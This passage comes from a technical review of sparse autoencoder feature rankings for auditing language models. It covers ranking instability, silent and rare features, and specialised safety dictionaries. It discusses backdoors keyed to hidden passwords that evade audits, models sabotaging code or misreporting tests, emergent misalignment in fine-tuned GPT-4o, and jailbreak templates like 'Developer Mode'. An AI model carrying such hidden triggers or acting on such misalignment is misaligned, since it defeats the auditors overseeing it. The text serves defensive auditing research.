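The problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking, and an auditor with little time would read the top 50 features first. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 features recurred and 60% of the top 300, which is better than the dictionary as a whole.

### One direction, many ways to rebuild it

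The cause is massive activations, a known phenomenon in language models. On a few tokens, often the first in a text, a handful of the numbers in the activation vector are enormous. Early layers write these values, and later layers attend heavily to the tokens that carry them. Since the activation vectors of these tokens lie almost along one line, that line becomes the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

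The dominant direction is well defined, but an SAE can reconstruct activations along it in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (14, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 14 reconstructs the activation exactly. Two features along (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with a strength of 25, also reconstruct it exactly, because they contribute (7, 24) and (7, −24), and the 24s cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the parts that cancel can point almost anywhere, so each training run can learn a different set of features.

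Cancellation also explains the high ablation scores. Removing one of the two features leaves (7, 24) or (7, −24), with a squared error of 625, while removing both leaves (0, 0), with a squared error of only 196. Each feature looks very important when removed alone because its partner's sideways part is no longer cancelled.

Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such features in each model, about 1% of the live features, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. To test the explanation, they removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature, leaving the dominant direction intact. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, removing the top 50 features one at a time raised the loss by a combined 4.8 nats, but removing 455 features at once, which should include most of those 50, raised it by only 2.4 nats.

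The models do depend on the dominant direction. Replacing its value with the average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. But the ablation scores do not accurately measure how much each feature contributes.

Recurrence depends heavily on the type of SAE. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strengths, so training doesn't favour one feature with a strength of 14 over two with a combined strength of 50. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total strength to GPT-2's SAEs, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Older ReLU SAEs, which already have this penalty, reached 95% to 100% in all eight models where the researchers tried them. BatchTopK SAEs had the same problem as TopK, and so did JumpReLU SAEs, which set a minimum strength for each feature.

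The experiments didn't include nested training. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs use BatchTopK, so their first group may contain the same unstable features. An ordered SAE could be less vulnerable because its shortest prefix has only one feature. When one direction dominates, that feature reduces the error most by pointing along that direction.

### Why the Gemma models look better

Across the ten models, the top 50 features recurred less often when the dominant direction held a larger share of the variance (correlation −0.93). That share is smallest in the two Gemma models, whose top 50 features recurred more often than average. The layer also matters, since at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B the dominant direction holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 recurred without any correction.

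The exception for Gemma depends on how the researcher ranks the features. When Delisle and Tan ranked them by gradient times activation instead of ablation, only 45.5% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, both below the average for the whole dictionary. An auditor who finds a stable ablation ranking therefore can't assume that the gradient ranking, which takes less compute, is stable too.

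The results also depend on the ablation method. Instead of setting a feature to zero, a researcher can replace each of its non-zero strengths with another of its usual non-zero strengths. This raised recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 features to 83%, but recurrence in Pythia-1.4B reached only 27.5%.

### Two remedies

The more thorough remedy, used by Delisle and Tan, is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before the activation returns to the model. In the models where the top features had recurred less often than average, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs also described the rest of the activation with 0.8% to 33.9% less error, and inserting them did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

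Auditors often work with published dictionaries that they can't retrain. For these, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. The remaining features have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, the average effect of a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats.

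Excluding the first token of each text from the ranking raised recurrence in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%. This probably wouldn't work in Qwen-2.5-7B, because the direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first token.

Stable features aren't necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings give better control over behaviour. They chose five features from a ranking's top 50 and copied the features' strengths from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, or the reverse. The edit counted as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are" and copying from a sentence where only another noun had changed made no difference.

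| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned features excluded | Excluded, with edits of double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 79% |

In the first three models, the original top 50 did no better than random features, even when the edits were twice as strong. This is the strongest evidence that an uncorrected ablation ranking can miss the features that control a behaviour. The corrected rankings did clearly better, but the task covers only a narrow piece of grammar, and no ranking worked on Pythia-160M in this version of the test.

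The dominant direction also distorts measures of reconstruction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. Energy rankings are probably distorted too, because features only partly aligned with the dominant direction need large strengths to rebuild it.

Excluding the direction could in principle hide something dangerous. Delisle and Tan report a somewhat reassuring result: classifiers that read sentiment, emotion or news topic from the activations were just as accurate without the direction. An auditor should still examine it once, as a single item.

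### Features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Very frequent features can also fill the top of a ranking, because they have many chances to contribute to the reconstruction or the output. They are often hard to interpret, and researchers have disagreed about whether they are faults of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

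Researchers removed from the activations every direction spanned by an SAE's very frequent features, then trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no very frequent features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned very frequent features again. The model's activations therefore contain something that is active most of the time, which an SAE should represent. The penalty that eliminated such features from Gemma Scope 2 may have spread this information over other features instead of removing noise.

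Most very frequent features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that an SAE needs two features to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative, because feature strengths can't be negative. In a one-dimensional case that the paper solves exactly, the best SAE uses one feature if the quantity is usually zero and an opposite pair if it is rarely zero. An auditor should review and ablate such a pair together, because each feature represents only the positive or only the negative values of the same quantity.

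In the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the very frequent features. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others, in the last layers, promote words that start with a certain letter. One pair mostly rebuilds the first principal component, which connects these features to the massive activations. Sun and colleagues also report that very frequent features span much the same space in every training run, though the individual features differ.

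Two of the groups would cause particular trouble in an audit. Features in the first affect the model's confidence. Ablating one pair made the model's predictions noticeably more certain, and the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling step that normalises activations. Such features can score high on KL divergence without promoting any particular behaviour.

The second group seems to change meaning between texts. In one text, a pair of features appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair appeared to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs and had a language model judge which side of the pair each continuation resembled. It rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. A fixed label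 can't describe a feature like this, so an auditor would have to interpret it separately in each suspicious conversation.

Most high-energy features will also be irrelevant to any one concern. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 features with the highest average strength from a dictionary of 32,768 for Pythia-70M and tested which ones carry information about the sentiment of film reviews. The test gives each feature a random copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to sentiment, and keeps the feature only if it is clearly more informative about sentiment than its copy. It kept 129 features, with an expected false-discovery rate of at most 10%. One of the three strongest fired on only 5% of inputs. The test shows only that the rejected features lack a detectable link to sentiment, though Enkhbayar calls them noise or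 spurious correlations. The method is useful when an auditor has labelled examples of the behaviour in question.

### Distilling a Matryoshka SAE by attribution

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, combine nested training with a ranking by effect on outputs. They started from a published Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 features for the middle of Gemma-2-2B and repeated the following cycle seven times:

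1. Score each feature in the smallest prefix by gradient times activation on many tokens, and take the 99th percentile of its scores.
2. Keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Start a new SAE with the core at the front of the dictionary. Copy and freeze only the encoder directions of the core features, which determine what they respond to, and train everything else from scratch.

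The final core is the 197 features that the method selected in both of the last two cycles. An auditor could read that many in about 16 hours. New SAEs built around the core had less feature absorption and did better on several other benchmarks, although automatic labels worked much worse when few features could be active at once.

As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another SAE with a core of 197 random directions. The random core's activity fell towards zero during training, while the distilled core stayed active. This shows that the selected directions are useful for reconstruction, but random directions are a weak baseline. A core of the 197 features with the highest energy would have been a stricter test of whether attribution adds anything.

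The study doesn't show whether early features matter more than late ones, because it scores only the core and the first group. The scoring rule is also a poor fit for audits, because a feature that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th-percentile score of zero and can't enter the core, however much it affects the output when it fires. The method also relies on gradient rankings of Gemma-2-2B, which Delisle and Tan found unstable in ordinary TopK SAEs. Keeping only features that survive two cycles may reduce this instability.

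### Features that match a concept but never fire

An ablation score of zero can mean that a feature has no effect, or that it never fired on the test inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit of a toy model, shows that the second case can easily be mistaken for a success. The network, described earlier, kept 22 of 32 concepts and dropped the 10 with the lowest weights, all less than a tenth of the largest weight. No SAE could recover the dropped concepts, but the network's behaviour couldn't depend on them either.

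For the 22 remaining concepts, the audit compared two TopK SAEs with 128 features each. One allowed 4 active features per input, which suited the data, and the other allowed 13. The audit matched each concept with the closest feature direction and counted it as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. It then presented each concept alone 500 times, recorded how often the matched feature fired, and measured the effects of ablation and steering.

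| | 4 active features | 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered by direction | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the feature never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Median effect of ablation on the concept, relative to other concepts | 134 | 68 |

The abstract gives a much higher figure for the worse SAE, 77% of recovered features. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 matched features never fired, but only one of those 17 had a similarity above 0.90. The rates of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 are the ones to use.

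The silent features were nearly perfect matches, with similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998. In each case, the network had placed two concepts in opposite directions on the same line, and the SAE had learned one feature for the line, which fired for one concept and stayed at zero for the other. Forcing the feature to a negative value still brought out the second concept, with an effect at least 143 times as large as the effect on other concepts. A monitor that tracked this feature's activation would therefore miss the second concept.

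The audit also included a published SAE for GPT-2 and 83 concepts defined by example sentences. Only seven concepts had a reasonably close match, even with the cut-off lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven matched features never fired for its concept. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for real models, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside toy data.

### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

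On this evidence, an ablation ranking is a reasonable guide to features' average influence on ordinary text if the top features recur in another training run and their effects don't come from cancellation. A feature's position in a nested dictionary is weaker evidence of its influence, because nobody has compared that position with the feature's measured effect. An auditor can use the nested order to choose which features to measure first, then rank those features by their measured effects.

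The following checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Find the dominant direction.** Run PCA on a sample of activations from the layer. If one direction holds most of the variance, leave the features aligned with it out of the ranking and review them as one group. In the affected models, the share was at least 93%, but the exclusion takes so little work that it makes sense at lower shares too.
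2. **Count how often each feature fires on the test texts.** Mark features that never fire as unmeasured, and don't give them a score of zero. Pair up very frequent features that point in opposite directions.
3. **Rank the features again with a different measure.** Compare KL divergence with cross-entropy, and ablation with gradients. If the top 50 changes a lot, use the ablation results and find out why the gradients disagree.
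4. **Train the SAE again from a new random start.** Count how many of the top 50 features recur, and compare that with a random 50. If retraining is too expensive, the ranking needs stronger support from the last check.
5. **Ablate and steer the features on the shortlist.** Ablate related features separately and then together. If removing the group does less damage than removing one member, the separate scores reflect cancellation. If it does far more damage than the separate scores add up to, the features are backing one another up, and the auditor should move the whole group up the list. Then steer with each group to see whether it produces the suspected behaviour.

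## Evidence on rare features and why importance rankings miss them

A feature's average effect is its average effect when it fires multiplied by how often it fires, so a rare but dangerous feature can rank near the bottom. Other rare features never enter the ranking because the dictionary lacks them or the test texts never activate them. Researchers have measured roughly how common a concept must be before a dictionary has a feature for it. They have also found thousands more safety-relevant features by training dictionaries on text about known dangers, but this method can still miss dangers nobody has thought of.

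Suppose feature A fires often and does little, while feature B fires hardly ever and does a lot:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fires | 1 token in 10 | 1 token in 10 million |
| Conditional effect (nats) | 0.01 | 5 |
| Average effect (nats) | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

B's conditional effect is 500 times larger than A's, but its average effect is 2,000 times smaller. If average effects fell in inverse proportion to rank, as energy roughly does, and A ranked 20th, B would rank about 40,000th. An auditor who worked down the ranking and spent five minutes on each feature would reach B after about 3,300 hours. If the model produced a billion tokens a day, B would fire about 100 times a day before then.

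An auditor may not be able to measure B at all. The probability that B never fires in a sample of 5 million tokens is (1 − 0.0000001)^5,000,000, or about 61%. To be 95% sure of seeing it fire at least once, the auditor needs about 30 million tokens. In a sample of 32,768 tokens, the size used in the earlier example of ablating every feature in turn, the chance of seeing it fire is 0.3%.

These figures assume that tokens are independent, but a concept usually comes up several times in one document and not at all in most others. If B fires ten times in each document that triggers it, the chance of missing it in 5 million tokens rises to 95%, and the auditor needs about 300 million tokens.

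### Rare features that rank low

A rare feature can rank low even when the dictionary contains it, the test texts activate it and the measurements are accurate, because the ranking uses an average. Nested training has the same bias, since it tends to order features by energy.

A rare feature can still rank high by energy if its activations are very strong. To match A's energy, B would have to activate 1,000 times as strongly as A. Massive activations show that a few tokens can dominate the variance, but there is no reason to expect dangerous concepts in particular to activate that strongly.

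A ranking can do more for rare features if it compares two sets of texts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, count how often each feature fires on safety-related prompts and on general ones. Their score for a feature is

log(p_safe / (1 − p_safe)) − log(p_gen / (1 − p_gen))

where p_safe and p_gen are the shares of prompts in each set that activate it. They also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A feature that fires on 0.1% of safety prompts and 0.001% of general ones scores 4.6. One that fires on 60% and 50% scores only 0.4, although the gap between its two percentages is 100 times larger.

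Li and colleagues applied the score to a public dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature for biological weapons scored 15.2, and a feature for punctuation and sentence structure had the lowest score, −7.3. Judging by the feature labels, 40 of the 50 highest-scoring features concerned safety.

The score is less useful further down the list. It was positive for 54,390 features, which would take about 4,500 hours to inspect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of these features have no real link to safety. For example, one for academic job titles fires because harmful prompts often ask the model to play an expert. The score also measures only relevance to safety, which is a weak proxy for harm.

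### Concepts that have no feature

Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts have a feature at each dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude could list every London borough when asked, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary.

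They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature and very rare ones almost never did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

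| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, even the largest dictionary is only slightly more likely than not to contain a feature for a concept as rare as B's. A dictionary would need about a billion live features for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

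The rule is rough, partly because searching for names produces some false matches, such as "lead" used as a verb. The SAE's training text also closely resembled Claude's, so the study can't distinguish concepts that were rare in the SAE's training text from concepts that Claude barely learned. The second kind matters less to an auditor. For example, the behaviour of the toy network that dropped its lowest-weighted concepts could not depend on those concepts.

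Features for rare concepts are also hard to find in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for features that match the annotated attributes of birds. For the rare attribute of purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved showed a bird with that colour.

A later paper, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), explains why SAEs miss rare concepts. The average training signal for a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature fires, so SAEs learn the directions of rare features slowly. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features whose firing frequencies are inversely proportional to their frequency ranks. In the paper's analysis, which holds the feature activations fixed, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn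 the slowest direction as the fastest. For Adam, the optimiser that many SAE developers use, a simplified version of the analysis finds that it takes at least 128 times as long.

Their own method, BeFOND, rescales each update to cancel the dependence on frequency. They tested it on a version of *SynthSAEBench* with as many learned features as true ones, and it detected the rarest quarter of the true features better than any SAE they compared it with. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a concept without disturbing the others, while the best standard SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens scored 0.748. That test doesn't focus on rare concepts, so the evidence about those comes only from synthetic data.

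Faster learning doesn't help if the training data never contain the concept. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) studies the common practice of saving storage by training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations. A concept with frequency p is absent from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and repeating those activations can't add it.

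They trained a dictionary of about 16,000 features on 20 million distinct activations, repeated 64 times. It explained at most half a percentage point less of the variance than one trained on 1.28 billion distinct activations. But a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being absent from the 20 million, and would occur about 13 times in the 1.28 billion. A dictionary that small would probably not learn such a rare concept anyway. For their largest dictionary, with about 128,000 features, 160 million distinct activations were enough for good reconstruction, but the same concept has a 20% chance of being absent from them. In either case, reconstruction error would not show that the concept was missing from the training data.

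*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and features. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, but training runs produced more consistent features when they had more data. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, adds that tests of whether a feature fires on the right texts don't show whether the SAE has found the important features. Label scores have the same limitation because they cover only features the SAE has found.

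### Concepts that several features share

A dictionary can split a rare concept across several features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest, with the features in the larger dictionaries each covering a narrower part of the concept. If eleven features divide a concept's occurrences equally, each has about one eleventh of the average effect that a single feature would have, so it ranks lower. Since related features tend to have similar directions, an auditor could group them and add up their scores before ranking.

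Grouping features wouldn't help if the concept were a combination of unrelated ones. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. Features for toxic chemicals, crowds and ventilation could similarly combine to represent a plan for an attack. Each would have a harmless-sounding label and fire mostly on harmless text, so nothing on an auditor's list would look suspicious.

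Absorption, where a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, divides a concept less evenly. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption increased with the number of distinct activations at two of the three dictionary sizes they checked, so more varied training data do not necessarily reduce it.

Which features fire can also depend on wording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured each feature's sensitivity, which is how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations with features that fire on at least half. As they increased both the dictionary's width and the number of features allowed to be active, the rarer features' sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while the common features' sensitivity stayed above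 0.95.

To separate the two causes, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three limits on active features. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 lowered the rarer features' average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while width made almost no difference. Raising the limit also improved reconstruction, so an auditor who chose an SAE by reconstruction error would tend to get the less reliable one.

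Most of the lost features had barely made it into the top k. When k is large, many features near the cutoff have almost equal scores, so a small change in wording can push one out. Among active features, 94% of those closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its close competitors when the wording changes, which raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points on new texts.

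A feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 misses half of the paraphrases, which roughly halves its measured average effect. Some of these misses are legitimate, because a feature may represent a particular word that the paraphrase removes. The "rare" features in this experiment also exclude rarer ones, which B. Huang and colleagues left out because they had too few examples to measure.

### Triggers that the ranking data lack

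A feature that never fires on the ranking data gets a score of zero, the same as a useless feature. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain company's name. If the ranking data never mentions the company, the ranking won't reveal this behavior, even if the dictionary has a feature for that name.

Deleting dead features before an audit can make this worse. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens. That test would count B as dead 37% of the time, and a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens 90% of the time. Most dead features are probably useless leftovers from training, but some may be rare features that the sample missed.

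Prompts about dangerous subjects help, but a result from Li and colleagues suggests that even a large set of them leaves many relevant features unmeasured. They had a language model read the labels of 129,130 features in the Llama dictionary, and it marked 11,470 as related to safety, though some of the labels may be wrong. About 24% of those 11,470 features never fired on TRIDENT-Edge, a set of roughly 19,000 harmful prompts designed to cover a wide range of risks and jailbreak methods. About 31% never fired on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

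An auditor can put an upper bound on how common an unseen feature is. If a feature never fires in n independent tokens, its true frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 5 million tokens, the bound is about one in 1.7 million. A feature at that frequency would still fire about 600 times a day in a model that produces a billion tokens daily.

Steering partly avoids the problem, because a feature can be forced on without its trigger being present. When Templeton and colleagues forced on the Golden Gate Bridge feature in an unrelated conversation, Claude described itself as the bridge. An auditor could steer with features that never fired and look for harmful output. This shows what a feature can do at the chosen strength, which may be higher than any it reaches on real text.

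If the ranking missed a concept that auditors can name, they can find out why by writing texts that express the concept in different wordings and checking which features fire. If one feature fires on nearly all of the texts, the dictionary has a feature for the concept, and auditors can measure its conditional effect directly. If different features fire on different texts, the concept is split among those features, and they should be scored as a group. If only broad features fire, the dictionary probably has no specific feature for the concept, and ranking the same features differently will not add one.

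### Specialised SAEs and tilted risk

Training a much larger dictionary is one way to get the missing features, but it would also take much longer to inspect. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, instead make the rare concepts more common in the training data. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of texts from the domain of concern.
2. Search a large body of general text for passages that resemble the seeds.
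3. Continue training a general-purpose SAE on those passages.

In a physics test, researchers started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text. They used these tokens to specialise an SAE with 16,384 features for the small model Gemma-2B. The model predicted physics text better with this SAE's reconstructions inserted than with those of an SAE that had continued training on general web text.

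Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially on physics texts in a different format from the seed examples. Training repeatedly on the seed examples improved results on similar texts but worsened them on texts in the different format. An auditor with only a few examples of a danger should therefore use them to find more text instead of training on them repeatedly.

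To test whether the specialised SAE had learned rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten words that each feature promotes most directly. The specialised SAE's lists included many more of the rare words in physics papers than the general SAE's lists did, and these words were often physics terms. The measure is indirect, because a feature can promote a rare word without representing the concept behind it.

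Even within a chosen domain, ordinary training favours the most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also replaced the average loss with a tilted one:

L(t) = (1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ) )

N is the number of items in a training batch, Lᵢ is the SAE's usual loss on item i, and t is the tilt. L(t) approaches the average loss in the batch as t approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as t grows.

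Suppose 99 items in a batch have a loss of 1 and one unusual item has a loss of 5:

| Tilt | Value of the loss | Weight of the unusual item in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 10 | 4.54 | almost 100% |

A high tilt makes training concentrate on whatever the SAE reconstructs worst. According to Muhamed and colleagues, this covers more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one, so they recommend it for detecting harmful behaviour. However, tilted training gives more weight to any text with high loss, whether or not it is dangerous, so a garbled web page with the highest loss in its batch could take up most of the training signal.

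They also tested specialised SAEs on a classifier built on the small model Pythia-70M. It had been trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied partly on gender. They removed the SAE features most responsible for this. With specialised SAEs, accuracy rose by 12.5% for the group on which the classifier had been least accurate. The result shows that specialised features allow cleaner edits, but it is weak evidence about finding rare dangers, because gender is a very common concept and the experiment used ordinary training, without the tilt.

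### Safe-SAIL's catalogue of safety features

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on text about pornography, politics, violence and terror and published 1,758 labelled safety features for the model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The list is short enough for auditors to read through, since one reviewer spending five minutes on each feature could inspect them all in about 147 hours.

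The candidate features came from comparing pairs of queries. A language model rewrote each query about a dangerous concept to remove the concept, changing as little else as possible. A feature that fires on the original but not on the rewritten version probably responds to the concept. How often the feature fires in ordinary text doesn't matter, so a very rare feature can qualify. To be listed, a feature had to fire on a large enough share of the queries about a concept, and most of the queries it fired on had to contain the concept. If the queries cover violence in general, a feature for one unusual weapon could fire on too few of them to be listed, so the categories need to be narrow.

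The team used the same pairs to choose how many features each SAE should allow to be active at once. The table shows the results for SAEs at one site in layer 17, each with 20,480 features:

| Active features allowed | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no usable safety features. Weng and colleagues suggest that when too many features are active, their directions overlap and each feature mixes several concepts.

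To check each label, a language model uses it to predict which segments of a text will activate the feature. Predicting activation strength at every token is more precise, but predicting by segment cost 55% less. The labels are only moderately accurate. For the SAE with 1,160 safety features, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.29, so an auditor should treat the list as leads to investigate.

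### The safety-adapted dictionary of November 2026

Li and colleagues adapted the same public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B on a larger scale, training it further on 654 million tokens, half general text and half safety text. The safety text came from 51 public sources and included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

Adding safety text to an SAE's training data can make a concept less rare. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text and once in 100,000 tokens of safety text. In an equal mixture of the two, it occurs about once in 200,000 tokens. A training set of 654 million tokens would then contain about 3,300 occurrences, compared with 65 in the same amount of general text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, the SAE would need roughly 200,000 live features, instead of 10 million, for an even chance of having one for the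 concept.

The adapted dictionary explained 84.3% of the variance on safety text, up from 73.0%, and did no worse on general text. On the TRIDENT-Edge prompts, 58,729 features had a positive safety score, an increase of 4,339. The new features included ones for money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes, and for jailbreak templates such as asking the model to enter "Developer Mode". A positive score is a loose standard, so the increase is an imprecise measure of new safety concepts. Most feature directions moved during training, so an auditor would have to relabel the whole dictionary.

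The practical benefits were mixed. Li and colleagues used each dictionary to choose 2,400 examples for safety training, then compared the resulting models. Their overall score combined avoiding harmful answers with not refusing harmless requests. With the adapted dictionary, it rose from 87.1 to 88.0 for one model and fell from 82.3 to 79.4 for another. The first model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.2% to 18.5% on one jailbreak benchmark but rose from 2.6% to 5.2% on another. Li and colleagues conclude that the general dictionary was good enough for choosing training data, but they didn't test whether the adapted one helps auditors find hidden behaviour.

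### Dangers that nobody has named

One objection to targeted training is that it finds only the dangers someone thought to name. This partly defeats the purpose of using SAEs, which Peng and colleagues recommend mainly for discovering unknown concepts. The objection is strongest for *Safe-SAIL*, whose four domains are all topics of conversation and so exclude features that make a model sabotage code or misreport test results.

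The objection is weaker for methods that need only a broad domain. Li and colleagues' SAE learned features for jailbreak templates because the templates were common in its training text, without being given a list of them. An auditor worried about deception could similarly collect text about fraud, espionage, cheating and cover-ups, and might find a feature for a kind of deception that nobody had listed. But the new danger must still occur in the collected text.

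Some methods don't need the auditor to name a domain. Tilted training emphasises whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, and BeFOND speeds up the learning of every rare feature, dangerous or not. Both should add rare features to the dictionary, but an auditor must still work out which of them matter. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) instead trains SAEs only on safe text, using about 206,000 activations per model, and then looks for inputs that are anomalous by comparison. This could catch an unfamiliar danger, but it could also flag harmless inputs that are unusual, and it can't detect a dangerous input before the model receives one.

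The hardest case is a hidden trigger that doesn't appear in any available text. If a backdoor responds only to a random password, retrieval won't find the password, and an SAE probably won't learn a feature for it. Sampling the uninspected features at random wouldn't reveal the password either. An auditor might still find the features that carry out the triggered behaviour, such as one for security flaws in code, because those also fire on ordinary text.

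## Investigations that used feature rankings to find unwanted behaviour

Several research teams have ranked a model's features, inspected the top ones and traced unwanted behaviour to a few of them. Most of these rankings compare two conditions, such as the same model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). None uses the feature order that nested training builds into a dictionary. SAEs have done worse than simpler methods in direct comparisons, and the successful investigations may have involved behaviour that was unusually easy to find.

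### Features that change after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (a different group from the one that trained ordered SAEs) looked for the cause among 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer. At five minutes per feature, one full-time reviewer would need about 88 years to read them all.

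The team narrowed the dictionary down in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers. Rank the features by how much their average strength rises, averaged over nine fine-tuned models.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misaligned answers.
3. Test those 40 at many strengths. For each feature, use the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features with the largest effects.
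4. Read texts on which the ten features fire.

The most effective feature ranked 10th. It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a persona, so the team named it "toxic persona". Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its strength also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

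This ranking relied on prompts already known to draw out the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore also ranked the features using only examples from the fine-tuning datasets, which an auditor could do without knowing what had gone wrong.

| Feature | Rank on fine-tuning data | Rank on the 44 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 58 | 10 |
| Sarcastic advice | 73 | 89 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 45 | 31 |
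| Sarcastic fiction | 47 | 55 |
| "What not to do" | 795 | 340 |
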